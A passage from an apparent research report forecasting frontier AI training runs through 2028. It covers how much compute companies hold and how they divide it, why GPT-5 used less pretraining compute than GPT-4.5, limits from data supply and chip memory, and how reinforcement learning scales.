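The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches require fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, while DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model. With batches that small, each update would take only about 0.27 seconds, so the exchange would last almost as long as the computing. A 10 GW run across distant sites is practical only if the extrapolation is roughly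 right or developers find ways to exchange less data.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because chips can generate many attempts at a task separately before the developer uses those attempts to update the model. The 10 GW design assumes that the whole run is pretraining, which makes it harder to spread out than a run that mixed the two.

#### What companies have built

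Developers already train models at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI used multiple data centers for GPT-4.5, and Google did so for Gemini 1.5, though the distances between them are not public. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly on one campus.

Google has long built its campuses for work on this scale. Before Nvidia's GB200 was shipping in large numbers, SemiAnalysis described a Google training campus with close to 300 MW, due to reach 500 MW the following year. Nvidia has tested a similar method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

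Microsoft has gone furthest in planning to train one model across distant sites. Its AI Wide Area Network is meant to connect data centers in different regions for this purpose, including Fairwater Wisconsin. Microsoft says the network supports up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what the 10 GW design needs on each link. At that speed, exchanging the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost 3 seconds for every 4.8 seconds of computing.

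For a model of 10 trillion parameters, a plausible size for 2026, the exchange would take only 0.4 seconds. It would also need fewer updates, because it would train on less data. Microsoft's network is probably fast enough for such a model, if the 400 terabits per second are available between the sites in question and not just in total across the whole network.

#### Whether one site is enough

In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep most training at single sites for the next two years. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 100,000 H100e, it would need about 2.5 million by late 2027, and Fairwater Wisconsin alone was expected to have twice that. A single site also has fewer network links that can fail and needs only one set of permits, but a company with several sites can use spare power wherever it is available.

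Fairwater is now running late, and the largest single site at the end of 2027 should have only 2 million to 2.25 million H100e. That is slightly less than the 2.5 million needed if training runs don't get longer, which Epoch AI noted is an assumption. If runs lengthen by 1.4-fold a year, about 1.3 million H100e would be enough. Single sites should therefore remain sufficient, or nearly so, until the larger ones open in 2028.

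A company without access to the largest site gains more from combining smaller ones. From February 2027, the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta should together have about 1.66 million H100e, almost twice as many as Wisconsin alone. At 40% utilization and using 8-bit numbers, they could perform 1e28 FLOP in 90 days, about 20 times Grok 4's training compute. Once the last nine Wisconsin buildings open in 2028, adding Atlanta would increase the total by only 17%.

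## Estimating the share one model receives

The conversion so far gave a whole site, or a whole gigawatt, to a single training run. An AI company can't do this with all its chips, because it also needs them for other work:

- Serving customers means running released models for subscribers, businesses and free users.
- Experiments are smaller training runs that test ideas, and they include models the company never releases.
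- Generating training data means having existing models write text or solve problems, then keeping the good results for the next model.
- Internal use means running models to write code and do research for the company's own staff.
- Post-training prepares a pretrained model for release.
- The final pretraining run produces the base of the next released model.

A forecaster needs to know the company's total compute and what fraction of it can go to training one model.

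### How much compute the companies have

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability that these figures refer to IT power, and converts the 2025 figure to 1.74 million H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

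The other four developers in the table are harder to estimate.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
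| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figure is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and OpenAI had an interest in making its lead look large. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business.

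Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips take three months to install after sale. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were in operation and the share would be 51%, although the longer delay would also reduce the totals for Google and Meta.

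Capacity has grown quickly since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's 2026 compute bill would reach $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

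Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, but Nesov expects only 3 to 4 GW. He leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run the models for their own customers. His definition is better for estimating a training run, because an AI company may not be able to move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's use of OpenAI models may have required up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself had, which could account for much of the gap between the forecasts.

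Long-term spending commitments help little in estimating how much compute a company will have in the next few years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports on the company's S-1 filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) cites other estimates of $518 billion and $807 billion, which count different things, and notes that the total is redacted in the public filing. Anthropic expects to spend some of the money by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. These figures are not enough to work out how many chips it will have in 2028.

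### Why the owner of a site is often not its user

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI states that it trains frontier models at Oracle's site in Abilene and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. The statement does not specify how much of Fairwater OpenAI uses.

Google, by contrast, uses only part of the compute it owns. It owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and about half of its AI compute went to Google Cloud. Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, and the rest serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind received about 46% of Google's operational chips, with a plausible range of one-third to two-thirds. Meta uses roughly half of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see.

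xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, for its own models, and Epoch AI assumes that xAI used all of the capacity until May 2026. That month SpaceX, which had already acquired xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic the entire site and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. The lease increased Anthropic's capacity by almost a quarter of its end-of-2025 total but didn't change the world's capacity.

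SpaceX has since found more tenants. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026, and the startup Reflection AI signed a deal for $150 million a month. If all three tenants pay the same price per H100e, Anthropic has about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2 and Reflection has about 45,000. That would leave SpaceXAI with about 1.05 million of the 1.75 million H100e at the two Memphis sites, or 60%. A forecaster who counted everything SpaceX owns there as SpaceXAI's would overestimate SpaceXAI's capacity by about two-thirds. The estimate is rough because older chips usually rent for less.

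### How companies divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of released models, cost only about $500 million. Most of the R&D compute went to experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last three months of the year.

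*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Excluding a single family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher than their share of spending at all three companies, because chips spend more time idle during experiments than during a final run.

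The split between R&D and customers varies more. OpenAI's inference took about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), paying customers accounted for at most 44% of its compute costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Free users took up to another 7% in 2026, leaving at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Anthropic said it had more demand than it could serve, so the low customer share doesn't mean it had spare chips.

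Companies can also quickly change how they split their compute. In April 2026, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reported that OpenAI had abandoned video generation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the decision by saying "we need to concentrate our compute", according to *GPT 6*, a page that collects statements about the model.

#### The share during a run

OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, but its largest run could have used a much larger share of its chips while it was under way. A company that gives a third of its chips to one run for three months uses about 8% of its compute for the year. To estimate the compute for a run, a forecaster has to multiply the company's capacity by the share used during the run.

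For four large models there is enough information to estimate it:

| Training run | Hardware used (H100e) | Company's capacity (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2024) | 40,000 to 100,000 | About 200,000 in mid-2024 | 20% to 50% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (announced 2025, never released) | 32,000 | 248,000 at the end of 2024 | 13% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100,000 | 203,000 to 337,000 | 30% to 49% |
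| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 250,000 | 1.74 million at the end of 2025 | About 15% |

These shares are rough. OpenAI's mid-2024 capacity is an interpolation between two year-end estimates, and the Behemoth share could be from 7% to 26% because Meta's capacity is uncertain. The range for Grok 4 comes from comparing the run with xAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and after Colossus 1 was complete. For Astra, "more than 100,000 GPUs" is only a minimum for the hardware, but OpenAI's capacity had also grown by the time it trained the model in 2026.

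The shares range from about 13% to 50%. xAI had few customers, so it could give one model a high share. OpenAI's share seems to have fallen between GPT-4.5 and Astra, while its capacity grew several times over. If shares keep falling, training runs will grow more slowly than the companies' total compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company can add a great deal of capacity and still give its next main model less compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Epoch AI's ranges for that run, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, imply between 1.2e26 and 5.7e26 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. The model was also expensive to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about it, lists prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o.

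GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, who told Transformer he believed the company thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. It would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

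Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. A developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

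In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new methods would match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is uncertain because it comes from limited data and depends on the test used to compare the models.

This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning requires many experiments and carefully designed tasks, and both take longer with a large model. Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon. It therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch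 AI doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to teach a small one.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A forecast based only on the company's growing capacity would have wrongly predicted a larger final run.

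#### The GPT-6 prediction

Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary, because post-training compute could grow so fast only by starting from almost nothing. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, increasing it further would require more total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than either model, but warned that a lack of good data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

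The prediction almost certainly held. PC Gamer reported that Brockman called Astra's run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Each GPU was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Even if GPT-4.5 was trained on 100,000 H100s, Astra's run would have used more compute unless it lasted less than 40% as long, assuming the same number format and utilization.

It is less clear whether pretraining compute started growing again. OpenAI attributes Astra to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much went to each. Brockman said a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment, so post-training may account for much of Astra's total compute.

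### A net estimate for 2028

Nesov's projection for 2028 starts with a company that has 10 GW at the end of 2027 and gives 3 GW of it to pretraining for three months. Under the earlier assumptions, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips performs about 6.2e27 FLOP in that time, so 3 GW perform 1.9e28, which Nesov rounds to 2e28.

The total of 10 GW is plausible. OpenAI's internal forecast was for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 10 GW from 1.9 GW takes growth of 2.3-fold a year, slower than its threefold growth in 2024 and 2025. The share is the weaker assumption:

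| Share of 10 GW | Power for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of a Mythos 5-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 GW | 6.2e27 | 12 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 GW | 1.2e28 | 25 | 10 |
| 30% | 3 GW | 1.9e28 | 37 | 14 |
| 40% | 4 GW | 2.5e28 | 50 | 19 |
| 50% | 5 GW | 3.1e28 | 62 | 24 |

No share in the table gives a hundredfold increase in training compute over Grok 4. That would take 8 GW for three months or 4 GW for six. A hundredfold increase over a Mythos 5-class model would take about 21 GW for three months, twice what the company has.

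Nesov assumes that the 2028 run still uses Blackwell chips. Newer chips would increase the estimate, since 3 GW of Nvidia's Rubin generation could perform 4.8e28 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, almost 100 times Grok 4's training compute. The estimate also depends on construction finishing on time. With capacity growing 2.3-fold a year, an eight-month delay would leave the company with 5.7 GW instead of 10, and a 30% share would then yield about 1.1e28 FLOP, or 22 times Grok 4's training compute.

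A 3 GW training run would also use much of the power capacity at a company's largest sites. It would need more than half of the 5.5 GW that OpenAI could have at its four big sites in 2028, and it would exceed the low estimate of 2.6 GW.

#### Nesov and the AI 2027 forecast

The same 10 GW appears in a forecast that gives pretraining almost none of it. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the hardware behind the scenario and expected the leading company to use around 10 GW by December 2027. He divides its compute as follows:

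| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running models to do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this split a best guess, not an informed forecast. He expected the leading company to average 1 million H100e during 2025, which is close to the average of about 900,000 implied by OpenAI's growth from 384,000 to 1.74 million. His 28% share for customers in 2026 is close to Anthropic's figures, but his 30% for 2025 is well below OpenAI's share, which was half.

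He seems to have overestimated training's share. He assumes OpenAI had an average of 250,000 chips in 2024 and assigns 40% of that compute to training. But the runs he describes, 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, would have used only 22% of it. He also expected the leading company to finish training a model with 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. That is roughly three to six times the estimated training compute of Astra, which OpenAI released seven months later.

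Dean's 1% for late 2027 makes sense only in his scenario, where the company has already trained a model with 2e28 FLOP by March 2027 and keeps improving it through post-training. Its AI systems do most of the research and can test far more ideas than human researchers could, so experiments become the best use of additional chips. A company in that position might never start the 2028 run, even if it had all the compute in Nesov's projection.

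Nesov's share of about a third requires a more ordinary future, in which a larger pretrained model is still worth its cost. At 2025 rental prices of $3.30 an hour per Blackwell GPU, using 3 GW for three months would cost about $8.6 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first half of 2026. A company with more customers than it can serve would also give up revenue by using those chips for training. A company can reduce this loss by training on new chips before it has enough customers to use them fully, or by training on older chips and serving customers with the newest.

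The forecasts differ less in total training compute. Dean still assigns 20% of the company's chips to training in late 2027, almost all of it for post-training, while Nesov counts only pretraining. But the same chips perform fewer FLOP in post-training. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and at most 20% for reinforcement learning.

The past runs suggest a share below Nesov's but far above Dean's 1%. If the leading company again uses 15% of its capacity for one model, as OpenAI did for Astra, a 10 GW fleet would provide about 9e27 FLOP in three months, or 19 times Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI's next large run should provide more evidence. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs (about 1 million H100e) online. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years,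 a run on all 400,000 would again use about 15% of that capacity.

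## Data and hardware limits on a much larger training run

To give one model the 2e28 FLOP that Nesov projects for 2028, a company would also need enough data to train the model and chips with enough memory to run it quickly. On current estimates, a run of that size would work, with some loss of efficiency. A run of 1.3e29 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Mythos 5, would strain both the data supply and chip memory.

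### Balancing model size and data

With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Compute-optimal training uses the combination that gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law:

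loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and its dataset are, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from a model that is too small, and B/D^β is the added loss from too little data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many small training runs.

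Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents on N and D in the loss formula are similar, so the penalties for limited parameters and limited data stay in balance when both grow by the same factor. N and D should therefore each grow roughly with the square root of compute. As a rule of thumb, then, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 100 times the compute.

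Researchers have to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters by experiment. The Chinchilla work found about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later found about 40 for its much larger Llama 3. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared such models at equal training compute. As the models became sparser, activating a smaller share of their parameters, the best model had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, and its loss fell. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same total compute covers more tokens.

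From their charts, Nesov reads that a model with one in eight parameters active needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. With one in 30 active, it needs six times as many. Combined with the Llama 3 figure, these ratios give three possible designs for a run of 2e28 FLOP:

| Share of parameters active | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
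|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 9.1 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 365 trillion |
| One in 8 | 120 | 5.3 trillion | 42 trillion | 630 trillion |
| One in 30 | 240 | 3.7 trillion | 112 trillion | 900 trillion |

These numbers are very long extrapolations. One of the main comparisons in Abnar and colleagues' paper used 1e20 FLOP, 200 million times less than the 2028 run. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five compute budgets, so the direction of the trend is fairly secure. But a model with a lower loss isn't always a better product. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss.

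### Nesov's model for 2028

Nesov chooses the sparsest of the three designs and assumes that a company has 200 trillion unique tokens. The run needs 900 trillion, 4.5 times as many. He splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the company trains on its data 2.1 times and uses a model with 2.1 times as many active parameters. That model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total, 24 times as many as his model for 2026.

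Repeating data 2.1 times should do little harm. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study found that training for up to about four passes over the data, called epochs, worked almost as well as training on new data. Additional epochs continued to give useful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at 40.

The equal split is only a rule of thumb, but experiments on small models give it some support. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of them and found that each extra epoch did more damage than the one before, especially in larger models. Beyond a certain point, enlarging the model works better than repeating the data again. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated data as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten epochs. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters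 and three epochs, and that model predicted text clearly better.

Nesov's rule gives almost the same answer, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. In the other two tests, the formula gave five epochs, while his rule gives about three. All these models were thousands of times smaller than the one he describes.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million when both were trained on only 200 million tokens. The larger model had seven parameters for every token, whereas Nesov's model has 25 unique tokens for every active parameter. If all its parameters are counted, though, Nesov's model has slightly more parameters than unique tokens, and it isn't clear which count matters for a mixture of experts. Lovelace and colleagues also cut the damage from making a model too large by about 70% with stronger weight decay,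 a setting that keeps parameters small during training.

### How much data there is

The figure of 200 trillion tokens, about half of them text, is an assumption. The largest datasets developers have disclosed are much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. The leading closed developers don't disclose the size of their datasets.

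In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if developers use only existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Images and video would add roughly 400 trillion if a model needs about 22 tokens for each image or second of video. Audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion.

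Much of this data is too poor to use. Filtering removed about 85% of the tokens collected for FineWeb, a public dataset of web text. If a developer discarded 80% of Epoch AI's estimated 900 trillion tokens of text, images and video, 180 trillion would remain, slightly more than half of them text. Nesov's assumption is therefore close to what Epoch AI's central estimates imply after strict filtering.

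Epoch AI's own range for usable data is far higher, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, but it already includes repeated passes over the same data and growth in the web by 2030. The upper end also depends on whether training on video improves a model's language and reasoning. Epoch AI found too little research to say whether it does.

The 2028 run is not very sensitive to these differences. With 100 trillion unique tokens, Nesov's rule gives three epochs and 11 trillion active parameters. With 500 trillion, it gives 1.3 epochs and 5 trillion active parameters. A run of 1.3e29 FLOP would need about 2,300 trillion unique tokens to avoid repeating data. With 200 trillion, the company would train a model of almost a quadrillion total parameters for 3.4 epochs. With 100 trillion, it would need almost five epochs, which is more than the 2023 study found a model could train for with little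 loss compared with using new data.

#### Synthetic data

Developers can also fill part of the gap with data that existing models generate. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics, or in programming, where a developer can run the code. But models trained on too much of this data can get worse, a problem called model collapse.

Generating synthetic data also uses compute. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, entirely on data the current one generates. To make the data good enough, the current model has to reason at length before writing, and Epoch AI calculated that this would take about as much compute as the training itself. A company with 2e28 FLOP in total would have only 1e28 left to train the new model. Epoch AI calls this very speculative, because no developer had shown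 that it works at that scale. In practice, a company would generate only the data it lacked, which would take less compute.

### Fitting the model into fast memory

A trained model is useful as a product only if it answers fast enough. For each token the model generates, the chips must read parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for one user's token, but a system that serves many users at once reads nearly all of them.

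One GPU can hold only a small part of a very large model. Nvidia therefore links 72 GPUs in a rack with connections so fast that the GPUs can work almost as one machine. A model that doesn't fit in one rack has to pass each token through several racks in turn, and every rack adds a delay.

Nesov turns this into a limit on size. He reserves half of a rack's memory for the model and half for the users' conversations, and he stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. A rack then holds about one trillion parameters for each terabyte (TB) of memory. He sets the target speed at up to 80 tokens per second, and assumes that the system triples its speed by guessing several tokens ahead. This leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model, which gives:

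maximum number of racks = 75 ms ÷ time to read a rack's full memory − 1, rounded down

For the GB200 the reading time is 24 milliseconds, so a model can span two racks. The table applies the rule to newer systems.

| System | HBM per rack | Racks per model | Largest model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 14 TB | 2 | 27 trillion parameters | In use |
| GB300 | 20 TB | 1 | 20 trillion | In use |
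| Rubin | 20.7 TB | 4 | 83 trillion | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra, on Nesov's assumption | 110 TB | 4 | 442 trillion | Reportedly 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra, with less memory | 28 to 37 TB | 4 to 6 | 147 to 166 trillion | In testing |

Nvidia announced 1 TB of memory per GPU for Rubin Ultra, or about 144 TB for a rack of 144 GPUs. Nesov expects shorter stacks of memory chips, which would give 768 gigabytes (GB) per GPU and 110 TB per rack. The last row assumes the same number of GPUs, with 192 or 256 GB each, and memory as fast as Rubin's.

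Nvidia recently cut the listed memory speed of each Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 TB per second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Reading a GPU's 288 GB now takes 15 milliseconds instead of 13. A model can still span four racks, but that leaves no spare time. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that AMD's competing Helios rack has 31 TB of memory. By the same rule, three of these racks could serve a model of about 93 trillion parameters.

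#### When the larger racks will arrive

Nvidia's first production shipments of Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, and Google, Microsoft and Oracle already have racks of them running, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

Rubin Ultra is much less certain. Nvidia planned to sell it in 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, with 144 GPUs. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that problems with a circuit board inside the rack had delayed Kyber to 2028 and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap after customers objected (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and that sources among Taiwanese suppliers didn't expect one to change Nvidia's chip plans.

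In the Japanese column *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (2026), the hardware writer Yusuke Ohara reported that Nvidia had abandoned Rubin Ultra's original design, with four processor dies in one package, after two rounds of prototypes warped and failed. He also described an alternative in which Nvidia links eight ordinary Rubin racks into a system of 576 GPUs. That system would have about 166 TB of fast memory, and two such systems could hold Nesov's 2028 model.

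Memory is also scarce. Nvidia has tested versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 GB of memory instead of the planned 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The three main manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory have sold all they can make through 2027.

#### What a delay would cost

Nesov's 2028 model has 240 trillion parameters, which is too many for Rubin racks to run at his target speed. It would also be too large for the Rubin Ultra versions with less memory.

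But the company could train a less sparse model with the same compute. If one in eight parameters were active instead of one in 30, Nesov's rule would give 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total. That model would fit in four Rubin racks. Based on Nesov's reading of Abnar and colleagues, the company would lose an efficiency gain equivalent to about doubling the compute, or somewhat less because the sparser model would be more limited by data. A delay to Kyber would therefore reduce the benefit of the 2028 run but not eliminate it.

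The same change wouldn't be enough for a run of 1.3e29 FLOP. Even with one in eight parameters active, the model would have about 300 trillion parameters in total, so the company would need hardware close to the original Rubin Ultra.

Companies have ways around the limit. They can serve the largest model slowly to customers who will wait, or use it only to train a smaller one. Google links its chips in much larger groups than Nvidia does, so companies that rent Google's chips, such as Anthropic, depend less on Kyber. Nesov calls the limit soft. He thinks it mattered most in 2024, when the best model for the available training compute would have had about 4 trillion parameters and servers could hold only about 1.3 trillion. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before it had many GB200 racks, was probably too large for its hardware, which would help explain its high price.

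### Spending the compute on reinforcement learning

A company that is short of data or memory can use more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) without making the model larger. Most of that compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, and a program or another model then scores the attempts. The company needs tasks that can be scored this way, but not trillions of tokens of new text.

RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *Predictable GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI then increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

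How much a model gains from more reinforcement learning compute depends on the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that performance levels off at different points for different methods, and that a method that looks better in a small run can be worse in a large one. A company that scales up the wrong method could waste most of the extra compute.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, then used RL to train them on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. They tried 36 combinations of the two.

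Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster during RL. In the range tested, every tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to a model's score. The best share of compute for RL rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% in the smallest of the four models compared. If the share also rose from 5% to 32% for frontier models, a company that increased total training compute 100-fold would increase pretraining compute only about 72-fold.

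RL mostly made the chess models more reliable. It clearly raised their chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra pretraining often raised the 16-attempt chance more than RL did. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

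These models had at most a billion parameters, and chess is much easier to score than most work. A test with a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same link between pretraining and later gains. The results suggest that RL can make use of a great deal of compute, but that a company will get less from RL if it stops improving its pretrained model.

### What the extra compute would buy

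Raw compute is the training compute counted so far. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation, and it improves with better model designs, data and training methods. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute. New data centers directly increase only raw compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker relate compute to METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute. To isolate raw compute, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family's models share training methods. The horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.45.

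The table applies that exponent to some of the ratios discussed earlier and compares the results with the 2019 to 2025 trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months.

| Increase in raw compute | Increase in time horizon, with the same algorithms | Equivalent on the 2019–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 11 months |
| 15-fold (Mythos 5 to Nesov's 2028 run) | 3.4-fold | 12 months |
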